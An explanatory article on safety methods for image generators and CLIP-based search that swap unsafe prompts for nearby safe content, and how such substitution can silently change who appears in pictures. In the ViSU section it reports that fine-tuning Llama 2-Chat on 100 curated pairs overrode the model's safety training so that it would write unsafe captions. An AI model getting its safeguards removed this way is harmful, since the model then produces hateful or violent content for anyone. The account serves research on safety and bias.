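# Social bias in safety methods that replace unsafe content with its nearest safe neighbor

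## What it means to replace unsafe content with a safe neighbor

An image generator makes a new picture from a written request, called a prompt, and an image search engine finds existing pictures that match one. Both can return violent, sexual or hateful material. Developers often deal with this by refusing unsafe requests. Other methods replace the unsafe request with a safe one that is close in meaning, and give the user a picture of that instead. This spares people who meant no harm a refusal, and a close replacement keeps more of what they asked for.

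These methods calculate closeness in meaning from numbers that a model learned from captioned pictures on the web. In those pictures, some groups of people appear more often than others as nurses, criminals or brides. A method for removing a gun from a scene may therefore also determine the gender and ethnicity of the child beside it, although nobody designed it to do so.

### Embeddings and cosine similarity

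The part of a model called the encoder turns a text or an image into an embedding, a list of numbers (typically hundreds of them) by which related items lie close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two embeddings. To compute it, multiply the matching numbers, add up the products, and divide by the two lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

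The nearest safe neighbor of an unsafe input is the item labeled safe whose embedding is most similar to the input's. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with an unsafe request at (3, 4) and safe captions at (4, 3) and (5, 0). Cosine similarity is the sum of the products of matching numbers, divided by the product of the two embeddings' lengths. All three embeddings have length 5, so the caption at (4, 3) scores (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96 and the caption at (5, 0) scores (15 + 0)/25 = 0.60. The caption at (4, 3) is therefore the nearest safe neighbor. A similarity of 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are at right angles. Length doesn't affect the score, so a caption at (8, 6) would also score 0.96.

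With real embeddings, the similarity score is a single sum over everything the encoder responds to, including setting, objects, people and tone. The embedding doesn't store "weapon" and "gender" separately, so two captions can get the same score for quite different reasons, and those reasons can't be identified from the score alone.

### How CLIP learns one space for text and images

CLIP, a pair of encoders from OpenAI, is the main example of a model that puts texts and images into the same space. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the public internet, as described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query. The query list started from every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia.

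For each training batch of N image-text pairs, CLIP computes the cosine similarity of every image with every text. An update then adjusts both encoders to raise the scores of the N true pairs and lower those of the N² − N wrong ones. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, which gave more than a billion wrong pairs per update. Over many updates, a photograph of a dog ends up near the words "a photo of a dog".

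This objective rewards anything that helps to tell the right caption from the wrong ones. If most web photographs with "nurse" in the caption show women, a woman's face is useful evidence for the word "nurse", and training will tend to pull the two together even if no caption states the connection. This produces an association, which is a measurable tendency of an encoder to place a social group closer to some concepts than to others. Researchers have found such associations in CLIP.

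### From embedding to picture

*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the design behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. One network compresses an image into a smaller array of numbers, called a latent, and can expand it back into an image. A second network learns to remove noise from latents. To make a new image, the system starts from random noise, cleans it up step by step, and expands the result.

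The prompt steers the cleaning through a mechanism called cross-attention. At several layers of the denoising network, each region of the unfinished image yields a query vector, and each piece of the encoded prompt yields a key and a value. The network compares queries with keys and mixes the values accordingly:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

Here d is the dimension of the vectors, and the softmax turns the comparisons into weights that add up to 1. A region's guidance therefore comes mostly from the parts of the prompt that match it best.

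The denoising network receives the prompt only as an embedding, so changing the embedding changes the picture without altering the text the user typed. The network also has to fill in whatever the prompt leaves open. If the prompt is just "a child", for example, a realistic picture still has to give the child a face and a skin tone.

CLIP is no longer the only text encoder used in image generators. *i1* (2026), an open recipe for building such generators, recounts that Stable Diffusion 1.5 relied on a CLIP-style text encoder and that later generators added or switched to T5, an encoder trained only on text. In *i1*'s own setup, relatives of T5 did better than a modern CLIP-style model. *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes the further move to large language models, such as Qwen3 in FLUX.2. Findings about CLIP therefore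 apply to the older generators and to search tools and safety methods built on CLIP, but they may not hold for FLUX.2.

Spingarn and colleagues also ran an experiment that bears on where to look for bias. They replaced each word's embedding with the average of that word's embeddings from unrelated sentences where it appeared at the same position. This removed all the information the encoder had added about the prompt as a whole, yet the images were about as good, and as faithful to the prompt, as before. The result suggests that much of a sentence's interpretation happens in the image model itself. The image model may also play a large part in determining who a bare word like "nurse" depicts, but that is an inference, because the experiment's prompts tested things like counting, colors and spatial relations.

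### Refusing, filtering, rewriting and substituting

Refusal and filtering both end without a usable picture. In a typical arrangement, described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a language model checks each request against policy before it reaches the image model and refuses requests that violate the policy. A separate monitor then examines the image model's inputs and the finished image, and blocks either if it finds a violation. The filter that shipped with Stable Diffusion replaces an unsafe image with a black one (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025, *SafeGuider*).

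Rewriting changes the words of the prompt. In *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation* (2025), a model examines the prompt and the picture generated from it. If the picture is unsafe, the model edits the prompt, under instructions to preserve as much of the original creative intent as possible. The result is an ordinary sentence, so anyone with access to the system's records can check whether "woman" has been changed to "man".

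Other methods work on the embedding directly. *InGuard* (2026), from a team at Alibaba, argues that conventional guardrails can only reject a flagged prompt, even where a small adjustment would have made it safe. Its classifier grades prompts as unsafe, risky or benign, and the system blocks the unsafe ones. For a risky prompt, it takes the relevant entries from a list of 34 concepts, such as "corpse" and "full frontal nudity", and weakens the parts of the embedding that point in their direction. This moves the prompt away from unsafe concepts without steering it toward a particular safe one. The full system, including blocking, reached safety rates of 97.9 to 98.8% across five open generators.

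Substitution means replacing unsafe content with safe content, either when a request arrives or by training the encoder to map unsafe content to safe content. *Safe-CLIP* (Poppi, Poppi and colleagues, 2023) uses training. It fine-tunes CLIP so that the embedding of an unsafe sentence lands near that of a safe partner sentence, and does the same for images. Given an unsafe request, a search engine that uses the altered encoder retrieves an image with similar but acceptable content, and Stable Diffusion with the same encoder generates one. Because the substitution is built into the encoder's weights, there is no rewritten sentence to inspect.

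### The gun and the child

Safe-CLIP paired every unsafe sentence with one fixed safe sentence, and some of the pairs were poor matches. *SafeR-CLIP* (Yousaf, Fioresi et al., 2025) gives the example of "A deadly looking gun on a table next to a child", which was paired with "A delicious looking bunt cake on a table next to fruit", a caption that keeps the table but leaves out the child.

Their remedy is to pair each unsafe caption with the safe caption in the dataset that has the highest cosine similarity to it. The gun caption then matches "A kid sitting at a table with some food". The principle, which Yousaf and colleagues call minimal intervention, is that the less an embedding has to move, the less the fine-tuning damages what CLIP has already learned. Their method maintained safety and averaged 60.2% accuracy on 11 image-classification benchmarks, compared with 52.2% for Safe-CLIP.

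The new match is clearly better than the cake, but it still falls short of a minimal edit, a safe version of the request that removes only the unsafe element. A minimal edit would be something like "a table next to a child". A nearest neighbor has to come from the candidate pool, the set of safe items available as replacements. Here the pool consists of captions from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs with short descriptions. The new match includes food because it is a caption written for a photograph of a child eating.

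Neither caption mentions the child's gender, ethnicity or country. But SafeR-CLIP uses both the COCO caption and its photograph as training targets, and the photograph shows a particular child. The selection step compares only captions, so that child's appearance becomes part of the training target without having directly influenced the choice.

### Who appears in the replacement

The gun caption does not specify who the person is, so the system has to decide who appears. Other requests do state an identity. For example, a user might request a Nigerian grandmother aiming a rifle when the pool contains an elderly white woman holding an umbrella and a young Nigerian man holding a fishing rod. Either could be the nearest neighbor, because cosine similarity has no rule that puts the person's identity ahead of the object she is holding. Both would be an identity swap, a replacement that changes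 the gender, ethnicity, culture or other group membership of the person in the request.

A skew in the replacements can be inherited or amplified, and the two call for different repairs. Inherited bias comes from associations already in the encoder or the pool. Amplification means that the output is more skewed than the model or data it came from. If 60% of the doctors in a pool are men and 60% of the replacements for unsafe requests about doctors show men, the method has inherited the skew. If 85% of the replacements show men, the method has amplified it by 25 percentage points. Because the result depends on the baseline, anyone reporting amplification has to name the data or model they compared against. This comparison doesn't establish whether the original 60% was acceptable.

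No known study has counted who appears in nearest-neighbor replacements, so the concern about bias rests on indirect evidence about the parts of the system and reasoning about how they combine. Standard safety scores don't provide this evidence because they measure only how often the output is unsafe. With the encoder from SafeR-CLIP, the average share of unsafe pictures that Stable Diffusion produced on a set of risky prompts fell from 37.1% to 16.0%, but that result could be the same even if every child in the safe pictures were a white boy.

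### Where bias can enter

These methods replace only requests that have been labeled unsafe, so bias can enter at the labeling step. If a classifier flags "two men kissing" but not "a man and a woman kissing", only the gay couple risks being removed from the picture, however fair the later steps are.

When a request is labeled unsafe, the encoder ranks the candidate replacements. Because of its associations, it can rank a caption about a man above an otherwise equal caption about a woman, or the reverse. The encoder can only choose from the candidate pool, so even an unbiased encoder cannot select a caption about a Nigerian grandmother if the pool contains none.

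When the replacement doesn't specify a person's appearance, the generator determines it. (An image search engine lacks this step because its pool already consists of finished pictures.) The developers of Stable Diffusion trained version 1 mainly on images with English descriptions, and they warn in their model card, a copy of which appears on the hosting service DeepInfra, that "white and western cultures are often set as the default". A neutral caption from a balanced pool can therefore still produce a skewed set of pictures. The effects of the replacement and the generator can also offset each other, so counting the finished pictures isn't enough to show where a skew comes from.

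### Why a silent replacement is hard to notice

When a system refuses a request or returns a black image, the user can see that it has intervened, and can rephrase, complain, or compare notes with someone whose similar request went through. A substitution produces a normal-looking picture, so the user has no sign that anything was replaced unless the system discloses it.

When a request names an identity, the user can at least see that the picture is wrong, but may easily blame the ordinary unreliability of image generators. When the request leaves the person's identity open, the user sees no error, because a boy at a table is a perfectly good answer to "a child", even if the system gives that answer to everybody.

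Deployed products also often return pictures in response to risky requests. OpenAI tested its system with prompts written to produce forbidden images. Across all policy areas, the model GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst returned a safe picture for 77.0% of the prompts, and the system blocked 21.9%. Sexual content was the exception, with 89.1% blocked. OpenAI does not explain how the safe pictures were produced, so the results are not evidence that it uses nearest neighbors. It counts each safe picture as a success but gives no figures on who appears in them. By November 2026, people were creating 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, according to its *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). Each person sees only their own few images, so a skew in who appears is visible only to someone who can count across many requests.

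## How current methods choose the replacement

A substitution method needs a rule for choosing what replaces unsafe content. The replacement, or target, can be a caption, a photograph, a single word or a region of the embedding space. An auditor has to identify this rule first, because it determines which safe items are candidates and how the method chooses among them.

### Fixed pairs in Safe-CLIP

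Ideally, an encoder would treat an unsafe sentence as if someone had taken out the unsafe part and left the rest alone. Poppi and colleagues express this goal with an imaginary cleaning function c:

T(t*) ≈ T₀(c(t*))

Here t* is the unsafe sentence, T₀ is the original CLIP text encoder and T is the retrained one. The cleaned sentence c(t*) is a minimal edit of t*. No large collection of unsafe sentences with clean versions existed, so the team took safe captions from COCO and had a language model add something unsafe to each one. The original caption serves as the clean version.

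The ViSU dataset has 165,000 sets of four items: a safe caption, its photograph, an unsafe caption and an unsafe generated image. A fine-tuned version of Llama 2-Chat wrote the unsafe captions. Fine-tuning on 100 curated pairs of safe and unsafe sentences was enough to override its safety training, and further training favored rewrites that were unsafe but still close to the original caption in CLIP's embedding space. An image generator trained on explicit material then drew a picture for each unsafe caption. The unsafe material covers 20 categories, including hate, nudity, theft and weapons.

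In Safe-CLIP, the target of an unsafe caption is the safe caption it came from. The language model that wrote the unsafe captions often changed far more than it needed to, so this target doesn't always keep the person in the request the same. In one example from Yousaf and colleagues, a man stealing from a cash register is paired with a man on a snowboard. In another, two women stealing from a store are paired with two couples walking in the rain with umbrellas. Some fixed pairs therefore changed who was in the scene before anyone introduced nearest neighbors. Yousaf and colleagues present these as examples of poor matching in general and don't count how many pairs change the people.

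Training on the pairs uses two kinds of loss, which is a number that training is designed to reduce. Redirection losses pull the embeddings of each unsafe caption and unsafe image toward those of the paired safe caption and its photograph. Preservation losses keep the embeddings of safe captions and photographs close to their positions in the original CLIP.

One of the redirection losses works like CLIP's training. Within a batch, it raises the similarity between an unsafe caption and its assigned photograph, and lowers the caption's similarity to every other photograph. Yousaf and colleagues object that some of those other photographs may also be good replacements. For example, if the batch includes a photograph of a child at a table beside stacked items, training pushes a caption about a gun and a child away from it.

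### How SafeR-CLIP finds the nearest safe caption

SafeR-CLIP uses ViSU but replaces its pairs with nearest-neighbor matches. In the notation of Yousaf and colleagues, the similarity of unsafe caption i to safe caption j is

s_ij = cos(T₀(t*_i), T₀(t_j))

The match for caption i is then safe caption j*:

j* = argmax_j s_ij

The argmax is the position of the largest value, so the top caption becomes the target however narrow its lead.

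The encoder in this formula is T₀, the original CLIP, and the matching happens once, before training starts. Any demographic association in the original CLIP can therefore affect the matches, and later safety training doesn't revise those matches. Anyone with access to ViSU and the CLIP weights can audit the matches by recomputing them all and counting who appears in them, without training a model.

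The team also tried matching captions with a different encoder, JINA-CLIP, and average classification accuracy was 59.0% instead of 60.2%. They attribute the gap to a better fit when the encoder being fine-tuned also does the matching. An auditor could compare the replacements from two encoders. Where the same unsafe caption is matched to safe captions about different kinds of people, the choice of person depends on the encoder and not just on the request.

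Training then uses what the team calls a relative redirection loss. For an unsafe image it is

loss = log(1 + exp(cos(u, a) − cos(u, b)))

where u is the image's new embedding, a is the original embedding of its unsafe caption, and b is the original embedding of the matched safe caption. Suppose the image starts with a similarity of 0.30 to the unsafe caption and 0.20 to the safe one. The loss is log(1 + e^0.10), or about 0.74. If training changes the similarities to 0.10 and 0.35, the loss falls to log(1 + e^−0.25), or about 0.58. Only the difference between the two similarities matters. Because the loss pushes the image away from its own unsafe caption and nothing else, it doesn't penalize other suitable safe captions as Safe-CLIP does.

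Further terms pull each unsafe caption directly toward its matched caption, and each unsafe image toward the matched photograph. The preservation losses carry over from Safe-CLIP and apply only to safe inputs. They help keep the embedding of "a Nigerian grandmother" where it was in the original CLIP, but no term in the loss protects her identity when the caption describes her with a rifle.

The order of training also depends on the matches. Yousaf and colleagues sort the pairs into easy, medium and hard by the similarity between the two captions. The first of nine passes through the data uses only easy pairs, the second adds medium pairs, and the remaining seven use all pairs. Difficulty depends on what the pool contains, so an unsafe caption about a Diwali celebration will probably count as hard if COCO has nothing like it. Such captions would enter training last and have the furthest to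 move.

### The photograph that comes with the caption

The matched caption's photograph appears in two of the four redirection terms, one that pulls the unsafe caption toward it and one that pulls the unsafe image toward it. A matched caption such as "A person riding a bike" gives no gender or skin tone, but the photograph shows both. Searching the matched captions for words like "man" and "woman" would miss this, so an auditor also has to look at the photographs.

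Safe-CLIP also trains on COCO photographs, but the two rules differ in how often they use each one. With fixed pairs, each set of four uses its own photograph once, so the targets as a whole have the same demographics as the dataset, although identities can still be swapped in individual cases. Nearest-neighbor matching can make the overall mix of people in the targets more skewed than the mix in the dataset, because one photograph can be the target for hundreds of unsafe captions while another is the target for none.

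Training with the relative redirection loss could pass such a skew to the encoder. The loss falls when an embedding moves away from the unsafe item and toward the safe one, regardless of which difference between the two the movement follows. If the unsafe image shows a woman with a gun and the matched photograph shows a man with a sandwich, a shift from "woman" to "man" can lower the loss, just as a shift from "gun" to "sandwich" can. One such pair would have little effect, but if thousands of pairs differ in the same direction, the encoder could learn the change of gender along with the change of object. This follows from the form of the loss, but no one has measured how large the effect is.

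### How much the matching contributes

SafeR-CLIP's eight-point gain over Safe-CLIP is in zero-shot accuracy, which measures how well an encoder sorts images into categories without training for that specific task. The original CLIP scores 74.3%, so safety training still costs about 14 points. To find out where the improvement came from, Yousaf and colleagues added their three changes one at a time:

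| Version | Zero-shot accuracy | Unsafe caption retrieves its paired safe image | Unsafe image retrieves its paired safe caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-CLIP | 52.2% | 14.5% | 23.8% |
| With relative redirection loss | 56.4% | 28.0% | 22.1% |
| With nearest-neighbor matching added | 58.6% | 27.9% | 25.0% |
| With easy-to-hard order added | 60.2% | 27.9% | 24.6% |

Matching accounts for 2.2 of the 8 points, although its share might have differed if the team had added the changes in another order. It had almost no effect on how often an unsafe caption was matched to its safe image. The full SafeR-CLIP method also made generated pictures little safer than Safe-CLIP did, with 16.0% unsafe on the team's main test against 16.1%. Using the nearest neighbor mainly helps CLIP keep more of its general ability. A developer who dropped the nearest-neighbor rule because of bias would risk losing about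 two points of accuracy, provided the new rule did no worse than the fixed pairs.

The team also tried averaging the two or three closest targets instead of using only the closest:

| Targets used | Zero-shot accuracy | Unsafe caption retrieves its paired safe image | Unsafe image retrieves its paired safe caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest one | 60.2% | 27.9% | 24.6% |
| Average of two | 59.6% | 26.6% | 21.6% |
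| Average of three | 59.9% | 25.5% | 19.4% |

Averaging three neighbors reduces accuracy only slightly but weakens redirection, especially for unsafe images. It would also make each target depend less on one photographed person, but it wouldn't remove a skew that all three neighbors share.

Retrieval scores on ViSU are hard to interpret because the answer labeled correct may be unrelated to the query, such as a snowboarder for a thief at a cash register. Yousaf and colleagues therefore built a cleaner test set, NSFWCaps. They started with captions from NoCaps, a collection with many objects that are rare or absent in COCO, and had a language model change only what was needed to make each caption unsafe. For example, the model added automatic rifles to a caption about people in a street with women in green, and kept the women. After filtering, 1,000 sets of four remained.

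On this test, an unsafe caption retrieved its original safe image 79.5% of the time with SafeR-CLIP, compared with 35.4% for Safe-CLIP. So SafeR-CLIP usually finds a minimal edit when the pool contains one. A real pool often doesn't, because nobody has added a safe counterpart for every request. The score also treats all wrong answers the same, whether the retrieved image shows a similar person or someone of another gender or ethnicity.

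### ShieldCLIP and better pairs

In September 2026, several members of the Safe-CLIP team published a successor, *ShieldCLIP* (Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues, 2026), which again uses paired counterparts. They built a new dataset, ViSUv2, of 195,000 sets of four from two photograph collections, COCO and Flickr30k. For each safe caption, the researchers computed its CLIP similarity to 578 harmful concepts, randomly picked one of the 50 most similar, and had a language model write it into the caption.

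Similarity is still used, but now to select the harm that fits a safe scene. This should keep the safe and unsafe captions closer together. It also changes where bias could enter. If CLIP places captions about one ethnic group closer to crime than it places captions about another, the dataset will contain more unsafe captions in which members of that group commit crimes. An auditor of ShieldCLIP would need to check which harms were assigned to which people.

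ViSUv2 labels each generated caption and image separately as safe or unsafe, and the training depends on the combination. If both are safe, training keeps both near their original embeddings. If both are unsafe, it moves each toward its real safe counterpart and keeps the two consistent with each other. If only one is unsafe, it moves only that one, toward its safe partner. In 30.5% of the generated pairs, the caption is unsafe and the image is safe, so training moves the caption toward a generated image. The people in these images reflect the generator's defaults, so an audit of the photographs alone would be incomplete.

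ShieldCLIP prevents harmful images much better than earlier encoders. The tests used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and I2P, a set of about 4,700 risky prompts that people wrote for image generators. Without protection, 38.1% of the images were harmful, compared with 21.8% with Safe-CLIP, 16.8% with SafeR-CLIP and 3.5% with ShieldCLIP.

Both the new data and the new training objective contributed. Safe-CLIP's objective with the new data gave 8.1%, and ShieldCLIP's objective with the old data gave 7.4%. This comparison didn't include SafeR-CLIP, so it doesn't isolate the effect of nearest-neighbor targets on safety. It does show that a developer can reach a low rate of harmful images without such targets.

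Twenty annotators also compared images from ShieldCLIP with images from a competing method and chose the one that better preserved the meaning of the prompt. Against SafeR-CLIP, ShieldCLIP received 73.8% of the preferences, with ties split equally. The question covered the prompt as a whole, so an image that changed the person could still win by keeping the setting and the action.

Published safety rates can depend heavily on the test. Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues found that SafeR-CLIP returned a harmful caption 70.3% of the time when the query was an unsafe photograph from a nudity dataset, slightly more often than the original CLIP. Yousaf and colleagues had reported 10.7% for photographs from the same dataset. The teams didn't use identical candidate pools, which may explain part of the gap. An auditor should therefore repeat the measurement with the pool the system will use.

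### Moving to a region instead of an item

Some methods have no matched caption. *Distorting Embedding Space for Safety* (Ahn and Jung, 2025) introduced DES, which trains the text encoder to move unsafe embeddings toward a "carefully calculated safe embedding region". *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes the target as a distant safe anchor and notes that DES also removes the direction of the unwanted concept.

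This is nearly the opposite of SafeR-CLIP's rule, and it works well for safety. In ShieldCLIP's I2P test, DES produced 3.9% harmful images. But a distant target gives less reason to expect the rest of the request to be preserved. Unsafe prompts about a Nigerian grandmother and a Norwegian teenager might end up in much the same region. Their identities would then be lost, and the image generator's defaults, rather than a particular neighbor, would determine who appears.

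DES also makes the generator somewhat worse at following ordinary prompts. Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues tested whether pictures contain the objects, numbers and attributes in the prompt, and measured 71.6 for DES and 76.3 for the unmodified generator. They also found that safety tuning can change which prompts are neighbors, so an auditor can't assume that neighbors computed with the original encoder are still neighbors after tuning.

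*SafeText* (2025) trains the text encoder to give unsafe prompts embeddings very different from their original ones, while keeping the embeddings of safe prompts close to the originals. The objective doesn't favor any new embedding over another at the same distance from the original, so the only way to learn who appears is to run the encoder and inspect the result.

The method in *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) repeatedly adjusts the embedding while each image is being generated. Each time, a function estimates how safe the finished image will be, and the system shifts the embedding in the direction that raises the estimate. If the function rates pictures of men as safer than otherwise similar pictures of women, the adjustment could change a woman into a man, even though the system doesn't choose from a pool of replacements.

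HySAC, an image search method from *Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models* (Poppi, Kasarla and colleagues, 2025), moves the request toward a safe region and then looks for a neighbor. It replaces CLIP's usual geometry with a hyperbolic space, a curved space that can represent tree-like hierarchies with little distortion. Training puts general items near the center and specific ones further out. It treats unsafe items as more specific versions of safe ones, so the order from the center outwards is safe texts, safe images, unsafe texts, and unsafe images.

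When an unsafe query arrives, the system can move it inward until it reaches the boundary for the desired kind of content:

q* = r + τ · (q − r) / |q − r|

Here q is the query, r is the root at the center, and τ is the distance from the root to the boundary. In a simplified two-dimensional example with the root at (0, 0), a query at (6, 8) lies at distance 10. If the boundary is at distance 5, the query moves to (3, 4), which is in the same direction from the root. The search engine then retrieves the items closest to the new position.

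Keeping the direction should preserve much of the subject. But moving toward the center also means moving from specific to general, so the person's nationality or age may fade along with the weapon. The result would then depend on which images the encoder places near the center as general pictures of a person. HySAC's safety results are mixed compared with SafeR-CLIP's. In the ShieldCLIP team's tests, HySAC returned fewer harmful images for unsafe captions from ViSU (18.7% against 37.1%) but more for those from ViSUv2 (32.1% against 21.0%).

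### Choosing a target word for concept erasure

Concept erasure edits an image generator so that it no longer produces a chosen concept. Many methods train the generator to respond to the unwanted word as it would to a different prompt, usually a neutral one such as "a photo" or an empty prompt.

In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) tested whether the choice of replacement matters. They generated 500 images for each of 25 concepts in five groups, such as dogs and vehicles. Erasing a concept mainly damaged closely related ones. Using a synonym as the replacement did the least damage but erased the concept poorly. Among non-synonyms, close relatives preserved other concepts best, for example when one breed of spaniel replaced another, or a moving van replaced a garbage truck.

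Their method, Adaptive Guided Erasure, automatically searches for such a target by finding a concept that makes the sum of two quantities large. The first is the difference between the edited generator's output for the unwanted concept and the original generator's output for the target, which rules out synonyms. The second is how much editing has changed the generator's output for the target, which favors closely related concepts. The method then adjusts the generator to make both quantities small for that target, and repeats the search. The target can also be a mixture of several words from the vocabulary, so it may have no simple name.

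In an experiment that erased five of ten object classes at a time, the edited generator produced recognizable images of the other five 73.6% of the time. The rate was 55.2% with the best competing method and 78.0% with no editing. So the advantage of a nearby target, which SafeR-CLIP found in an encoder, also holds for a quite different part of the system.

For "nudity", the targets found during the search included "Model", "Drawing" and "Toy". In a request about a person, "Toy" may remove the person altogether, while "Model" would keep one but bring in whatever age, gender and body type the generator associates with models. Bui and colleagues examined how strongly the targets were related to different body parts, but not who appeared in the pictures.

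### Choosing a new prompt for each request

*SPOT* (Lee, Yoon and Kang, 2026) leaves both the encoder and the generator unchanged and replaces the prompt itself. A prompt counts as safe if the average risk score of the images it produces is at or below a threshold τ. Safe prompts stay as they are, and the ideal replacement for a risky prompt is the nearest safe one, where distance is the angle between the two prompts' sentence embeddings. A smaller angle means a higher cosine similarity, so this is also a nearest-neighbor rule, although the pool is in principle every safe prompt anyone could write.

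Since nobody can search that pool, a language model proposes a handful of rewrites. Its instructions are to keep the main entities, composition, background and style, and to change only unsafe cues. The system ranks each rewrite c′ of the prompt c by

J(c, c′) = d(c, c′) + α · max(0, risk(c′) − τ)

and keeps the one with the lowest score. Here d is the distance, risk is the language model's estimate from the text alone, and α sets the penalty for exceeding the threshold. The search can repeat from the new prompt. The generator then makes a picture, and a model that can read images checks it against the same threshold. If the picture fails, the whole process starts again. When the attempts run out, the system returns the last picture even though it failed.

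The formula allows the risk estimate to override closeness. In an invented example, a request shows two men, τ is 0.10 and α is 2. A rewrite that keeps both men has distance 0.15 and estimated risk 0.20, so it scores 0.15 + 2 × 0.10 = 0.35. Another rewrite changes one man to a woman and has distance 0.25 and estimated risk 0.05. Its risk is below τ, so its score is just its distance, 0.25. The method selects this second rewrite because its score is lower, although it is further from the request. A language model that rates two men as riskier than a man and a woman could therefore cause an identity swap. Lee and colleagues describe the instructions to preserve entities as practical guidance, not a guarantee.

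SPOT reduced the inappropriate-content score from 0.36 to 0.06 on I2P prompts with one version of Stable Diffusion. It is also the easiest of these methods to audit, because each replacement is an ordinary sentence.

### Replacements learned in training

SafeR-CLIP uses the matched caption only as a training target, so users never receive it. The embedding of a new unsafe prompt depends on what the encoder learned from all the pairs. A single odd match may have no visible effect, but a pattern across many matches can affect prompts that were not in the dataset.

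The list of matches is therefore evidence of what the encoder learned from, but an auditor still has to test how the encoder handles new requests. For an image generator, the auditor does this by generating pictures. In a search engine, the altered encoder also runs a new nearest-neighbor search over the engine's own images for every query. The system therefore has two pools, one of training captions and photographs and one of searchable images, and either can be skewed. With SPOT, by contrast, the operator can trace each changed picture to a particular replacement prompt.

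The table sets out where an auditor should look for each method.

| Method | Rule for choosing the target | Pool | When the substitution happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-CLIP | The caption from which the unsafe one was made, with its photograph | COCO captions and photographs | Learned in training |
| SafeR-CLIP | The safe caption with the highest cosine similarity, with its photograph | COCO captions and photographs | Learned in training |
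| ShieldCLIP | The paired counterpart, depending on separate labels for text and image | COCO and Flickr30k, plus safe generated items | Learned in training |
| DES | A distant safe anchor | No list of items; a calculated region | Learned in training |
| Adaptive Guided Erasure | A closely related concept that is not a synonym, or a mixture of concepts | A vocabulary of words | Learned when the generator is edited |
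| HySAC | A point closer to the center of the space, then the nearest items | The images or captions available for search | At each request |
| SPOT | The closest rewrite, with a penalty for estimated risk above a threshold | Rewrites proposed by a language model | At each request |

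## How a weak association can decide the whole replacement

Even if an encoder associates nurses with women only slightly, SafeR-CLIP's nearest-neighbor rule can pick a woman for every request about a nurse.

### Two nurses and one winner

Suppose an embedding has three numbers. The first measures how strongly a text is about a hospital scene. The second measures gender, positive for female and negative for male. The third measures content unrelated to hospitals. The request "a nurse covered in blood" is at (0.9, 0.2, 0). Its wording doesn't mention gender, so the 0.2 comes from the encoder's association between nurses and women. (This example omits an axis for blood, which would lower both of the scores below by the same factor.) The pool holds two safe captions, a female nurse at (0.9, 0.3, 0) and a male nurse at (0.9, −0.3, 0).

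The products add up to 0.81 + 0.06 = 0.87 for the female nurse and 0.81 − 0.06 = 0.75 for the male nurse. In both cases the two lengths multiply to about 0.875, so the cosine similarities are about 0.995 and 0.857, and the method selects the female nurse. Because the calculation involves no chance, it selects her every time anyone repeats the request. A slight association in the encoder therefore results in replacements that are 100% women.

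With a weaker association, such as a request at (0.9, 0.01, 0), the scores are 0.952 and 0.945, and the method still picks the female nurse every time. The two captions tie only if the lean is exactly zero. In the theory behind SPOT, Lee and colleagues define the ideal replacement as a random draw among equally near prompts, but exact ties will be rare among real embeddings.

The 100% figure applies to one wording, but people phrase requests differently, and each phrasing has its own embedding. With these two captions, the method picks the female nurse whenever the request's gender value is above zero, so the overall share of women depends on how large the average gender value is compared with the variation between wordings. If the gender values of nurse requests follow a normal distribution with an average of 0.2, women make up 98% of the replacements when the standard deviation is 0.1,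 84% when it is 0.2, and 69% when it is 0.4. An auditor who tries only one wording could therefore greatly overestimate the skew or miss it.

A real pool also contains thousands of captions that differ in much more than gender. A caption may be the closest match because it mentions a corridor or a second person. The gender association decides the outcome mainly when the best male and female captions are otherwise about equally close.

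### Drawing at random

A system could instead draw the replacement at random and give closer candidates a higher chance. A standard formula for this is

p_i = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T)

where s_i is the similarity of candidate i, and T, called the temperature, controls how much the differences matter. For the original request at (0.9, 0.2, 0), a temperature of 0.1 gives the female nurse about 80% of the draws and the male nurse 20%. At 0.5 the split is 57 to 43. As T approaches zero, the rule turns back into always taking the closest.

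With random draws, the strength of the association matters again. At a temperature of 0.1, the request with a lean of only 0.01 gets the female nurse 52% of the time, while the nearest-neighbor rule selects her 100% of the time. The 100% therefore comes from the selection rule as much as from the encoder. A higher temperature also produces more poor matches, which limits how much random sampling can help.

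### When a stated identity changes

Now suppose the user asks for "a male nurse covered in blood", at (0.9, −0.2, 0). With both nurses in the pool, the scores simply switch places and the male nurse wins with 0.995. What happens when the pool has no good caption about a male nurse depends on how poor the best available one is, and on how strongly the request expresses gender:

| Request | Best male caption in the pool | Its score | Score of the female nurse | Who appears |
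|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male nurse (0.9, −0.2, 0) | Male nurse (0.9, −0.3, 0) | 0.995 | 0.857 | A man |
| Male nurse (0.9, −0.2, 0) | Male nurse with some off-topic content (0.9, −0.3, 0.5) | 0.880 | 0.857 | A man |
| Male nurse (0.9, −0.2, 0) | Man in a largely off-topic scene (0.6, −0.3, 0.6) | 0.723 | 0.857 | A woman |
| Male nurse, gender more prominent (0.9, −0.6, 0) | Man in a largely off-topic scene (0.6, −0.3, 0.6) | 0.740 | 0.614 | A man |

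The third row is an identity swap. To see why it happens, scale every embedding to length 1, so that the cosine is just the sum of the products. Part of that sum comes from identity and the rest from everything else. Call the best candidate with the requested identity "same" and the best one with a different identity "other". A swap occurs when

rest(other) − rest(same) > identity(same) − identity(other)

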